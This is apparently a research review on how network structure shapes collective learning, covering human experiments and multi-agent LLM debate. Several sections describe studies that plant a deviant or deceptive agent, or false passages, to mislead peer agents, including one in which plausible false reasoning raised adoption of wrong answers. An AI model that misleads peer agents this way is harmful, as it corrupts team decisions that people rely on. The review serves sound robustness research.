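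Other human experiments produced different results. In the data science competitions reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slow networks outperformed those with fast ones in every trial. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Group members tended to settle on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed, and less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

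Part of the disagreement may come from how members use what they learn. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* summarises work by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic on two ways of copying. Copying the best visible solution spreads solutions fast and works well in sparse networks, which slow the spread. Copying the most common solution is slower, because several people have to adopt it first, and works better in dense networks. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents could also combine their different skills to find solutions none would have found alone. A line of agents did better than a complete graph when agents mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than individuals working alone.

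These accounts all require a group to keep considering several solutions for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats sparse networks as only one way to do this, alongside individual inertia and transmission errors. In a 2025 overview of the field, Zollman himself concludes that network structure and belief have no simple relationship.

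### The same search with language models

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the Mason–Watts task with 16 copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a point on a 101-by-101 grid and received a payoff between 0 and 100. Each agent could see all earlier choices and payoffs of its three neighbours. Each type of agent played 480 games, one for each combination of the eight original graphs and 60 new landscapes.

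With the standard prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so sixteen agents learned only what one could have learned alone. In a second condition, He and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt telling each agent to choose its first point at random. This raised the average payoff over the game by 9.44 points.

The choice of graph mattered much less. With random starts, each extra link in the average path length lowered the payoff by 1.37 points, or about 2.3 points between the fastest and slowest graphs. Longer paths also lowered payoffs for humans. With the standard prompt, the estimated loss was 0.41 points per link and not statistically significant. He and colleagues conclude that varied starts restored the network effect. This is plausible, because agents that all know the same thing gain little from fast sharing. But both estimates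 are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

By the final round, the graph made no measurable difference in either condition. The agents had crowded together by then, averaging two or three grid cells apart, compared with ten for humans. They also copied more than humans did. In 86% of moves after round 1, agents with random starts chose a point close to one a neighbour had just tried, compared with 77% under the standard prompt and 54% for humans. But copying was more weakly correlated with payoff among agents (0.42 with random starts and 0.25 with the standard prompt) than among humans (0.69). The agents may have followed their neighbours' positions without paying enough attention to the payoffs.

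Slow networks had no advantage even on the most rugged landscapes, although copying this heavy might be expected to favour them, as Lazer and Friedman predicted. He et al. also reanalysed 232 of the human games. When they counted each game separately, they found that faster graphs did better (p = 0.010), but the evidence was weaker when they averaged the games by graph (p = 0.082), since there are only eight graphs. The human result that others have tried to explain is therefore open to some doubt, and the experiment with language models tested only one model and one prompt template.

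### A biased source

So far every member has been honest, and misleading results have come from bad luck, which averages out over time, unlike a biased member's reports. Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), added a biased agent to Zollman's model and concluded that it prevents the community from ever converging to the truth. Honest scientists in this setting do better when they are highly connected to one another, which reverses the advantage of sparse graphs.

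The four-researcher example can show why. An honest test of the better treatment is favourable 60% of the time and unfavourable 40%, so each test adds a net 0.2 favourable results on average. Suppose a biased member reports an unfavourable result every round and the others treat it as honest. Five honest testers are then needed to cancel it out. In a ring, an agent next to the biased member has at most two honest sources, itself and its other neighbour, and will drift towards the false belief. In a complete graph with ten honest testers, everyone drifts towards the truth, although the biased reports slow them down. With only three or four honest testers, everyone in the complete graph drifts the wrong way, whereas in the ring only two agents receive the biased reports directly. In this example, more links help only if they bring in enough honest evidence.

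One of Holman and Bruner's two remedies lets agents choose whom to trust, so the network changes as they learn. Agents that come to distrust the biased member can stop listening to it and still receive everyone else's results. A fixed sparse graph, by contrast, removes links regardless of which agents they connect.

A biased source can mislead without lying. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a strategy of the tobacco industry, which publicised genuine studies that favoured it. In their model, scientists test a new option as before, while policy makers see some of the scientists' results but run no tests. A propagandist sees all the results and passes only those that favour the worse option to the policy makers. In many runs, the policy makers became almost certain that the worse option was better, even though the scientists had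 reached the correct conclusion.

Policy makers who read more scientists were harder to deceive. For example, suppose ten scientists each publish one equally strong result per round, eight for the truth and two against, and the propagandist forwards the two. Each scientist whom a policy maker reads contributes on average 0.6 net results for the truth. Three scientists contribute 1.8, which is too little to offset the two forwarded results, but four contribute 2.4, which is enough. A policy maker may also receive a forwarded result from both its author and the propagandist, and the model's policy makers count it both times. Checking whether each result is genuine would not help, because the propagandist forwards only genuine results.

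Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers found in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science* (2025) that when agents are unbiased, a highly connected scientific network makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory. An observer may therefore benefit from hearing many scientists, but be worse off if those scientists influenced one another too early.

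### What carries over to debate

Zollman notes that the scientists in his model can get trapped in a wrong answer only because they have to produce the evidence themselves, whereas passive observers might still receive evidence about an option they had abandoned. Debaters answering a fixed question run no experiments, so they don't face this trap. A debater that has adopted a wrong answer still has the question and can find the error by working through it again. If a unanimous team keeps a wrong answer, its agents are more likely to be following one another than to lack evidence.

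The models also assume that each result is new, independent evidence. Debaters share the question and often the underlying model, so five wrong solutions may all contain the same mistake. Hearing more peers therefore helps them less than it helps Zollman's scientists. This weakens both the case for dense networks against a biased source and the hope that debaters will correct their errors if the debate runs long enough. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found a similar division in human groups of 16. When people's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, the group gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. Debaters who all have the same information have no facts to gather, so only the loss of variety in theories would apply to them.

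Search tasks also differ from debate because each solution gets a score, so an agent can see when a neighbour has found a better one and copy it. In most debates, agents have to judge a solution by the argument for it. Shi and colleagues' formula-fitting task, in which the ring did worse than no communication, is closer to the search experiments because agents could measure how well each formula fit.

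Debates may be too short to benefit from delay, even where it would otherwise help. Zollman's six-agent groups needed hundreds of rounds to succeed. Most debates stop after a few, which gives a correct minority little time to persuade the others.

Rosenstock and colleagues found the Zollman effect roughly where groups are small and wrong answers look about as good as right ones. Both conditions can hold in debate, since teams are small and some questions are that hard. Sparse debate should therefore help most on hard questions, if it helps at all. The agents' first answers also need to vary, because if every agent makes the same mistake in round 1, there is no right answer to spread, whatever the graph. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that changing the first prompt can achieve more than rearranging the links.

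The models of biased sources most resemble a debate with a deceptive agent. But honest scientists in those models can test the false claim against new results every round, while honest debaters have only their own reasoning and one another's arguments.

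## How much does cutting links block errors, and how much corrections?

Cutting links blocks a large share of both errors and corrections. Shen and colleagues measured the two effects across the same range of graphs and found that a single agent's answer, whether false or correct, influenced the team less in a chain than in a complete graph. Their headline figures of 19% for errors and 10.5% for corrections seem to favor cutting links, but the score behind them gives a changed answer less weight in a dense graph. Without that weighting, the chain seems to block roughly half or more of each.

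### Forcing one agent to be wrong or right

The team had six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role. They answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. For each graph, Shen and colleagues collected 500 questions the team had answered correctly and 500 it had missed. On the first set, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. On the second, they put the correct answer in one agent's prompt.

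The researchers studied errors by removing links at random from a complete graph until only a chain remained, and corrections by adding links to the chain until the graph was complete.

The two interventions aren't exact opposites, because the helpful agent knew the right answer but didn't necessarily have an argument for it. An agent that had found the mistake in a peer's reasoning might have persuaded more of the team.

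Shen and colleagues record flips of the team's final answer with a measure they call the Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect, or CAPE. For agent i in graph G on question Q,

CAPE(i, G, Q) = 1 if forcing agent i's answer changes whether the team is right, and 0 otherwise.

Agent 3's CAPE on a question is 1 if its false answer changes the team's final answer from right to wrong. It is 0 if the team keeps the right answer or switches from one wrong final answer to another.

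The second measure, the Total Counterfactual Topology Effect or TCTE, combines these results into a score for the whole graph:

TCTE(G, Q) = (1/N) · Σ CAPE(i, G, Q) / √d(i),

where the sum runs over all N agents and d(i) is agent i's degree. Shen and colleagues divide by the square root of the degree because agents with many links are likely to have more influence, and they wanted to adjust for this.

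For errors, TCTE was highest in the complete graph and up to 19% lower in the chain. For corrections, it was lowest in the chain and 10.5% higher in the complete graph.

### Turning the scores back into flips

TCTE weights each flipped answer by one over the square root of the agent's number of links, so it differs from the share of answers that flip. In a complete graph of six agents, each agent has five links, so a flip counts as 1/√5, or about 0.447. In a chain of six, a flip counts as 1 for the two agents at the ends and 1/√2, or about 0.707, for the four in the middle, which averages 0.805. A flip therefore counts 1.8 times as much, on average, in the chain as in the complete graph.

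If a forced false answer flipped 40% of results in the complete graph and 30% in the chain, TCTE would be 0.18 and 0.24 respectively. The chain would look more prone to error even though fewer of its results flipped. The weighting works against both of Shen and colleagues' findings, so it cannot have produced them, but it makes the effects look smaller than they are.

These calculations count an agent's incoming and outgoing links together. The paper doesn't specify which links count toward an agent's degree, but if only one direction counted, both graphs would have an agent with degree zero and the formula would divide by zero.

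It is also unclear whether 19% and 10.5% are relative changes or points on the TCTE scale. Elsewhere in the paper, a "5.11% improvement" in accuracy is a rise of 5.11 points, from 62.71% to 67.82%. The table converts both readings into flips, assuming every agent in a graph is equally likely to cause a flip.

| If the percentages are | Error flips that the chain blocks | Correction flips that the chain blocks |
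|---|---|---|
| relative changes | 55% | 50% |
| points (0.19 and 0.105) | at least 68% | at least 57% |

Under the relative reading, the chain's TCTE for errors is 0.81 times the complete graph's. After adjusting for the weights, the chain's flip rate is 0.45 times the complete graph's (0.81 × 0.447 / 0.805).

If the reduction is read in points, the chain's TCTE is 0.19 below the complete graph's. The complete graph's TCTE is at most 0.447, the value it would have if every forced answer flipped the result. At that maximum, the chain's TCTE would be 0.257 and its flip rate 0.257 / 0.805, or 32%, which is 68% lower than the complete graph's 100%. If the complete graph's TCTE were lower, the 0.19 drop would be a larger share of it, so 68% is the minimum reduction in flip rate.

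In relative terms, the chain reduces errors and corrections by nearly the same amount, although the headline figures suggest that it prevents almost twice as many errors as corrections. Both relative reductions depend on which agents in the chain cause the flips. If only the end agents or only the middle agents caused them, the reduction could be anywhere from 49% to 64% for errors and from 43% to 60% for corrections. These ranges overlap too much to show that the chain blocks errors better than corrections.

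### Reruns and message order

Random sampling can change a team's answer without any interference, so a team that got a question right partly by luck may miss it on a second run. Some of the flips in both sets would probably have happened anyway, and Shen and colleagues don't report a rerun without the forced answer. In a later experiment, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026, *Corrupting Ties*) compared the changes after an intervention with those from random sampling alone.

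The questions may also have differed between graphs, since the researchers built the two sets separately for each graph. The questions that a more accurate team misses are likely to be harder, so a correction may fail because the question is hard, even if every agent receives it.

Message order limits how far the results apply to ordinary debate. The six agents wrote in a fixed sequence, and messages travelled only forwards. In the complete graph, each agent read all the earlier ones, which made 15 one-way links. In the chain, each agent read only the one before it. In both graphs, agent 1 could never receive a correction, and a false answer from agent 6 could not reach any other agent, though it could still affect the final answer.

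The agents wrote in turn, so the chain caused no delay, and the experiment compares reading a message directly with receiving it through relays. In the complete graph, an average of 2.5 agents read a message directly, taken over the six possible senders. In the chain, a message reaches an average of 1.3 agents if each agent repeats it with probability 1/2, and 2.2 if the probability is 9/10. Agents that fail to repeat half of the messages they receive could therefore account for much of the reduction in flips.

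In a debate where all agents write at once, missing links also delay messages, so a chain might block more errors and more corrections than it did here. But links in such a debate run both ways, so a mistaken agent can hear from the agents it misled.

### The evidence for moderate density

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU was highest in graphs of moderate density, between the chain and the complete graph. They attribute this to such graphs having few enough links to limit errors but enough to spread corrections. They used this finding to build a method for choosing links. Two earlier methods for removing links, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, balanced limiting errors and spreading corrections no better than random graphs of moderate density.

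The accuracy figures come from teams in which no answer was forced. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiment measured the spread of answers separately from accuracy. The experiment shows that accuracy peaks at intermediate density and that errors and corrections both spread more in dense graphs, but it doesn't test whether this difference in spread causes the peak in accuracy.

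The same paper compares fixed graphs on six benchmarks using GPT-4o, a newer model. MMLU tests knowledge, HumanEval tests programming and the other four test mathematics. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Chain | Random graph | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 153 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 80.1 |
| AQuA | 254 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
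| MultiArith | 600 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| Average | | 84.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 |

The random graph did best on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over the chain was often tiny. On MMLU, agents in the random graph answered 129 questions correctly, compared with 127 in the chain and 126 in the complete graph. The evidence against the complete graph is stronger than the evidence against the chain, since the complete graph came last on five benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 on 1,000 MMLU questions, the chain beat it by 1.5 points with five agents and by 2.4 points with seven or nine.

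The evidence against the complete graph may itself depend on the one-way message order. The original debate method by Du and colleagues, in which every agent normally reads every other agent, averaged 87.5% on the same six benchmarks, higher than all three graphs in the table and 5.4 points above the one-way complete graph. How agents take turns and combine their answers may therefore matter more than the number of links.

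### When do extra links help?

Removing links can help or hurt on ordinary questions, and *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of each. On an MMLU question, trimming the graph removed a useful source of knowledge, and the team switched from the right answer to a wrong one. On a word problem, a team with a trimmed graph went from wrong to right, although according to the paper, random differences between the two runs may have contributed.

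The net effect depends on how often each situation occurs. Let A be the share of questions that a team answers correctly when nobody interferes. A deviant agent is present on a share p of those questions, and flips the team's answer with probability h. On a share q of the questions the team would miss, one agent knows better and flips the answer with probability g. Together, these agents change the share of correct answers by

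(1 − A)·q·g − A·p·h.

Extra links raise both g and h. They improve accuracy if the increase in (1 − A)·q·g is larger than the increase in A·p·h.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a deviant flips 10% of right answers in a chain, 12% in a graph of intermediate density and 20% in a complete graph. An agent that knows the right answer flips 16%, 28% and 32% of wrong answers in the same graphs. The table shows the net change in correct answers for three teams that each answer 1,000 questions.

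| Team | Right answers at risk from a deviant | Wrong answers that one agent could correct | Chain | Intermediate graph | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team, deviant present on half of the 800 questions it gets right | 400 | 50 | −32 | −34 | −64 |
| Weaker team, an informed agent on half of the 500 questions it misses | 50 | 250 | +35 | +64 | +70 |
| Team that often has a deviant or an informed agent | 200 | 150 | +4 | +18 | +8 |

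The strong team does best with the chain, where it loses 40 right answers to false claims and gains 8 from corrections. With the complete graph, it loses 80 and gains 16, so its net loss doubles from 32 to 64. The weaker team gains far more right answers from corrections than it loses to false claims, and it does best with the complete graph.

In the last row, the intermediate graph has the highest net gain because it spreads most of the corrections that the complete graph does but few of the errors. If its flip rates were halfway between those of the other two graphs, at 15% for errors and 24% for corrections, its net gain would also be halfway between theirs, at 6. A moderate density is best only if the first links added to a chain mostly spread corrections and the later ones mostly spread errors.

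If extra links multiply both flip rates by the same factor, they also multiply the net effect by that factor, and the best graph is always either the sparsest or the densest. Shen and colleagues' results come fairly close to this. On the relative reading, the complete graph produces 2.2 times as many error flips as the chain and 2.0 times as many correction flips. The balance they propose is possible, but the scores for the sparsest and densest graphs don't establish it.

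Real teams differ widely in how many of their mistakes an agent could correct. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten agents, all linked to one another, and counted the questions that the team got wrong but at least one agent got right. With Qwen2.5-7B on hard exam questions, these made up 13.7% of the total, and the team was right on 60.7%. If a deviant were present on every question, extra links would be worthwhile only if they raised g at least 4.4 times as much as they raised h (60.7 / 13.7). On hard word problems, where the shares were 5.7% and 58.8%, the ratio would be 10.3.

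With Ministral-3-8B on the same word problems, however, the team was right on only 20.7% and wrong on 32.3% even though an agent had the correct answer. Extra links would then help even if they raised h by one and a half times as much as g. These shares are only rough guides because they were measured at the end of a debate, after the agents had influenced one another. On multiple-choice questions, an agent may also have guessed the right answer, in which case it might not be able to persuade the others.

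### Measurements on newer models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the measurement of both errors and corrections on newer models. The main evidence therefore still comes from a single benchmark and from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. In July 2026, Niu and colleagues listed the GPT-3.5 experiment among the closest predecessors to their work.

Models may differ greatly in how they respond to peers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on word problems, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers from one round to the next and fixed 18.8% of their wrong ones. Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% and fixed 10.7%. Every agent in these debates was linked to every other, so the results don't show how cutting links would change these rates. But the balance between blocked errors and blocked corrections measured with one model could easily reverse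 with another.

Two newer experiments varied the number of peers without planting an answer, and neither found a clear peak at moderate density. When each Qwen agent read two, four or nine of its nine peers, accuracy was 59.7%, 56.7% and 58.8% on word problems, and 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on exam questions. Reading four peers was slightly worse both times, though the differences are small. The agents read a new random set of peers each round, so the experiment tested density without a fixed graph.

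Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. Each agent read between two and six peers, for up to ten rounds. When the agents relied only on one another's text, accuracy rose with every added peer, from 69% to 74% with GPT-3.5, from 71% to 76% with GPT-4o and from 70% to 75% with Llama 3.3. Most of their tests instead used a formula to combine the agents' judgments, weighted by confidence. Under the setting that usually worked best, GPT-4o was most accurate with six peers and Llama 3.3 with five.

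These results conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that complete graphs do worse, but the studies also differ in their tasks and message order. Han and colleagues warn that dense teams can agree on a wrong answer with high confidence, so a deviant agent could still affect dense teams more even if their average accuracy is higher.

Other recent studies planted false or biased answers but no corrections. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked the share of agents holding an error over time in different graphs. Errors quickly reached most of the team in graphs that were densely connected or had a hub, and spread more slowly in decentralised ones. The paper's model separates being exposed to an error from adopting it, which could help explain why flip rates differ between graphs.

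Chataigner and colleagues replaced selected agents' answers with biased ones in five types of graph. They tested Qwen and Gemma models on three yes-or-no prediction tasks, with 1,000 cases each. Results changed more in chains and rings than in densely connected graphs, whereas Shen and colleagues found the opposite for errors.

Their main team-level measure is the share of final decisions that change, with no adjustment for degree. They also record whether individual agents move towards or away from the planted answer, because some models move away from it. Planting correct answers in the same design, on questions the team had missed, would show how much cutting links blocks corrections as well as errors, with both measured by changed decisions.

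## Do agents accept corrections more readily than false claims?

In the experiment that tests this most directly, agents accept corrections slightly more readily than false claims, but some small models become more confident in almost any claim they discuss, true or false. These acceptance rates matter because a missing link has an effect only if the reader would have acted on the message. If readers accepted every correction and rejected every false claim, cutting links could only do harm. If they accepted both equally often, a missing link would block both in the same proportion. Li and colleagues found that agents tend to follow the majority of the solutions they read, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of a claim being true from the effect of how many agents support it.

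### Teams with false passages

Becker and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B in teams of three copies of the same model, where each agent read what the others wrote. The teams solved commonsense puzzles with two options (WinoGrande), judged whether actions were ethical (ETHICS) and answered factual questions that combine several facts (Complex Web Questions, or CWQ). One, two or all three agents read a false passage. The table shows the accuracy of debate minus the accuracy of the vote described earlier, in which agents read the same passages as in the debate but never talk.

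| Task | Model | One misinformed agent | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Llama | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| WinoGrande | GLM | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| WinoGrande | GPT-OSS | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| ETHICS | Llama | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| ETHICS | GLM | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| ETHICS | GPT-OSS | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| CWQ | Llama | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| CWQ | GLM | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
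| CWQ | GPT-OSS | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.11 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never clearly better than the vote, but with a misinformed majority it usually scored higher, by up to 0.24. The clearest exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate made teams worse no matter how many agents had read the false passage.

When two agents are misinformed, most of the recovery doesn't seem to depend on the third agent correcting them, because debate gained almost as much on average when all three had read the false passage (0.10, against 0.12 with two). A false passage doesn't always mislead the agent that reads it. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent began with the intended wrong answer only 30% to 64% of the time, so even a fully misinformed team often contains a right answer. Debaters can also reconsider over several turns, while the voters answered once.

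Uninformed agents rarely persuaded a misinformed agent to correct its error. In teams of five on WinoGrande, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started wrong ended up right. For Llama, the share rose from 15% with two uninformed peers to 36% with four, but the other two models showed no clear benefit from more uninformed peers. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the misinformed agents, which they could have done without any links between agents.

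### Does one true passage do more than one false one?

Becker and colleagues also ran debates in which one or all three agents read a true passage that supported the right answer. On WinoGrande, agents appear to accept true passages more readily than false ones. The table shows gains and losses in accuracy relative to a debate without passages. Each share is the fraction of the three-passage effect that a single passage produced.

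| Model | Gain from one true passage | Gain from three | Share | Loss from one false passage | Loss from three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.047 | 0.058 | 81% | 0.042 | 0.170 | 25% |
| GLM | 0.034 | 0.052 | 65% | 0.063 | 0.233 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.039 | 0.081 | 48% | 0.060 | 0.212 | 28% |

Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the accuracy gain from giving true passages to three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. In absolute terms, however, a single false passage lowered the accuracy of Llama's teams almost as much as a single true one raised it, and for the other two models' teams the false passage had the larger effect. The shares differ so much because three true passages could raise accuracy only a little. Llama's teams, for example, already answered 82.5% of the questions correctly without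 any.

The final vote could produce this pattern even if agents ignored each other. On a question that the team narrowly misses, two agents are wrong and one is right, so one more right vote corrects the team's answer. The heavy losses from three false passages must include many questions on which all three agents would normally be right, and a single wrong vote doesn't change the team's answer on those. Becker and colleagues didn't test this explanation by giving true passages to agents that vote without talking, so the shares don't show that agents believe true messages more readily.

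True information also had a weaker advantage on CWQ and ETHICS. On CWQ, one informed agent passed on 27% to 50% of the gain, while one misinformed agent passed on 8% to 35% of the loss. With GLM, true information had no advantage (27% against 35%). On ETHICS, true passages made no measurable difference because the teams already answered nearly all the questions correctly, while one false passage lowered their scores by 0.06 to 0.18.

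### Adoption and the order of speaking

On WinoGrande, an uninformed agent that disagreed with the misinformed agent in the first turn adopted that agent's answer in the second turn 18% to 28% of the time. When it disagreed with a correctly informed agent that had the right answer, it adopted that answer 54% to 76% of the time. On CWQ, the ranges were 10% to 32% for the misinformed agent's answer and 32% to 46% for the right answer. The rates for right answers are imprecise because each is based on 17 to 57 cases.

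Most of this difference could come from the third agent, which is usually right. When it is, a correct agent shown a false claim has one peer who agrees with it and one who disagrees, while a mistaken agent shown a correction has two peers who disagree. An agent that follows the majority would therefore accept corrections more often without recognising the truth. Consistent with this, agents adopted the informed agent's answer about as often as that of any uninformed dissenter, so having the true passage did not make an agent detectably more persuasive.

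A misinformed agent wasn't unusually persuasive either, but it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. It therefore had many more chances to persuade a peer.

The misinformed agent's place in the speaking order also mattered. The agents wrote in the same order every turn, and others adopted the misinformed agent's answer 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Each prompt showed the current draft for the agent to accept or improve, and the last speaker had probably written the draft that started the next turn. No agent has this advantage in a debate where all agents write at once. Where agents write in turn, moving a deviant to an earlier position might contain its claim as effectively as removing some of its links.

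### Comparing right and wrong answers with equal support

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the effect of an answer being correct from the effect of a majority holding it. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the analysis covers 1,040 on which they disagreed. Starting from its first answer each time, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing their answers with the reasoning.

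Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so many changes that look like persuasion in a debate would happen without any message. The instruction to reconsider caused some of these changes. Among the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29% adopted a peer's answer after being shown what their peers had answered. Of these 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

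These counts can't be compared directly because right and wrong agents differ in how many peers share their view. Hao and colleagues therefore grouped agents by the number of peers that supported their first answer and gave each group the same weight in both calculations.

| What the agent saw | Wrong agents that adopted an available right answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
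| Peers' answers | 33.1% | 24.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

Agents accepted corrections more often than false claims, by between eight and nine percentage points, which is more than chance would explain. Reading the reasoning behind an answer raised both acceptance rates by seven or eight points, so the gap barely changed. The reasoning made agents easier to persuade, but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

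The number of correct peers had a much larger effect. When the researchers constructed the peers' answers, agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer among four, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary runs, 49% of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone had no correct peer, so no communication graph could have brought them a correct answer in time.

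A lone correct peer may still be useful to agents that are already right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how agents change their minds, cites a finding by Kumarappan and Mujoo that a single correct dissenter can sharply reduce how often agents yield to the others. If so, a missing link between agents can do harm even when the correction it would have carried would not have changed any agent's answer. The study itself separates the effect of a peer's stated answer from that of its reasoning, because an agent may copy the answer without following the reasoning.

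A deceptive agent can also make a false claim more convincing. Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer present a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it and 87% of the time when the peer added plausible reasoning about the question. On the same cases, the rates were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The experiment had no matching test with right answers, but the eight-point advantage was measured on honest peers' mistakes and might not hold against an agent that writes false arguments on purpose.

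### Adoption along a path

Even if agents are only modestly more likely to adopt a correction than a false claim, the correction's relative advantage grows with distance from the source. Suppose each agent adopts a false claim from a neighbour with probability a and a correction with probability c, and passes on only what it has adopted. If each adoption is independent, an agent d steps away adopts the false claim with probability a^d and the correction with probability c^d.

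The table uses two pairs of values. The first, a = 1/3 and c = 2/3, is purely illustrative. The second consists of the rates Hao and colleagues measured when agents read both answers and reasoning.

| Steps from the source | False claim, a = 1/3 | Correction, c = 2/3 | False claim, a = 0.32 | Correction, c = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 30% | 3% | 7% |

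In the illustrative case, the truth's advantage over false claims doubles with every step, from 2 to 1 beside the source to 8 to 1 three steps away. Distance stops a larger share of false claims than of corrections, but 56% of corrections have also failed by the second step and 70% by the third. With the measured rates, the advantage after three steps is only 2 to 1, and 93% of corrections have failed.

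Whether cutting a link helps depends on the differences between adoption rates before and after the cut, not on their ratios. If the cut replaces a direct link with a three-step path, then in the illustrative case the chance that the reader adopts a false claim falls from 9/27 to 1/27, a drop of 8/27. The chance that it adopts a correction falls from 18/27 to 8/27, a drop of 10/27. The cut therefore blocks more corrections than false claims if the two are equally common. If each adoption counts equally, the cut helps overall only when false claims are more than 1.25 times as common as corrections. The measured rates give a threshold of about 1.2.

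Real agents respond to several neighbours at once, whereas this calculation assumes they weigh one at a time. According to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier work found that agents in a network respond to disagreement roughly as if there were a threshold, rarely changing their position when few neighbours disagree with them and usually changing it when many do. The jump from 14% to 61% in Hao and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern.

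If agents change their answers when a large enough share of their neighbours disagrees, a lone correct agent should be more convincing in a ring, where its message is half of what each neighbour reads, than in a complete graph of five, where it is a quarter. If the threshold is instead a number of neighbours, a lone correction may fail in both. The same applies to a lone false claim, so a threshold alone doesn't make agents accept corrections more readily than false claims.

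### Making agents more sceptical

The rates a and c depend partly on the agents' instructions. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to every agent's prompt, warning that extra information might be wrong and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, this raised accuracy by up to 0.18 under voting, with a clear gain in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. When only one agent had read it, the gains were smaller and not always clear. The clear ones ranged from 0.06 to 0.10. The warning adds little to the prompt and requires no change to the graph.

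When the passages were true or absent, the warning changed accuracy by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But each test used roughly 100 to 150 questions, so the tests could have missed a real loss of a few points. For GLM on CWQ, the warning raised accuracy by 0.11 when all three agents had a false passage and lowered it by 0.06 when all three had a true one.

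The warning concerned documents, but Hao and colleagues found that encouraging agents to be more independent of their peers also suppressed corrections. They gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of agents they predicted were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Among these agents, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy didn't detectably change. The researchers could predict which agents were likely to adopt a peer's answer, but not whether doing so would help them. Agents that score and discard messages face the same problem.

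### Models that agree with almost anything

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that a model's own tendency to agree matters far more than the graph. The study covers eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 measurements, a model received a claim and a confidence that it had supposedly already stated. In most of them it also read a peer's confidence, and the rest served as controls without a peer. Dhayalkar computed the new confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible two-digit answer, which avoids the randomness of sampled text. The peer's influence is

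weight = (new confidence − old confidence) / (peer's confidence − old confidence).

An agent at 40% that hears a peer at 80% gives the peer a weight of 1/4 if it moves to 50%, and −1/4 if it drops to 30%. Treating debate as averaging rules out negative weights, but 5% to 24% of the updates had one, depending on the model.

The 45 claims included 15 true ones (for example, water expands when it freezes) and 15 popular myths (for example, bats are blind). The table shows the average change in confidence after two agents heard each other, and the final positions of simulated populations on false claims.

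| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims | Populations on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.23 | +0.25 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.10 | +0.10 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | −0.07 | reject |
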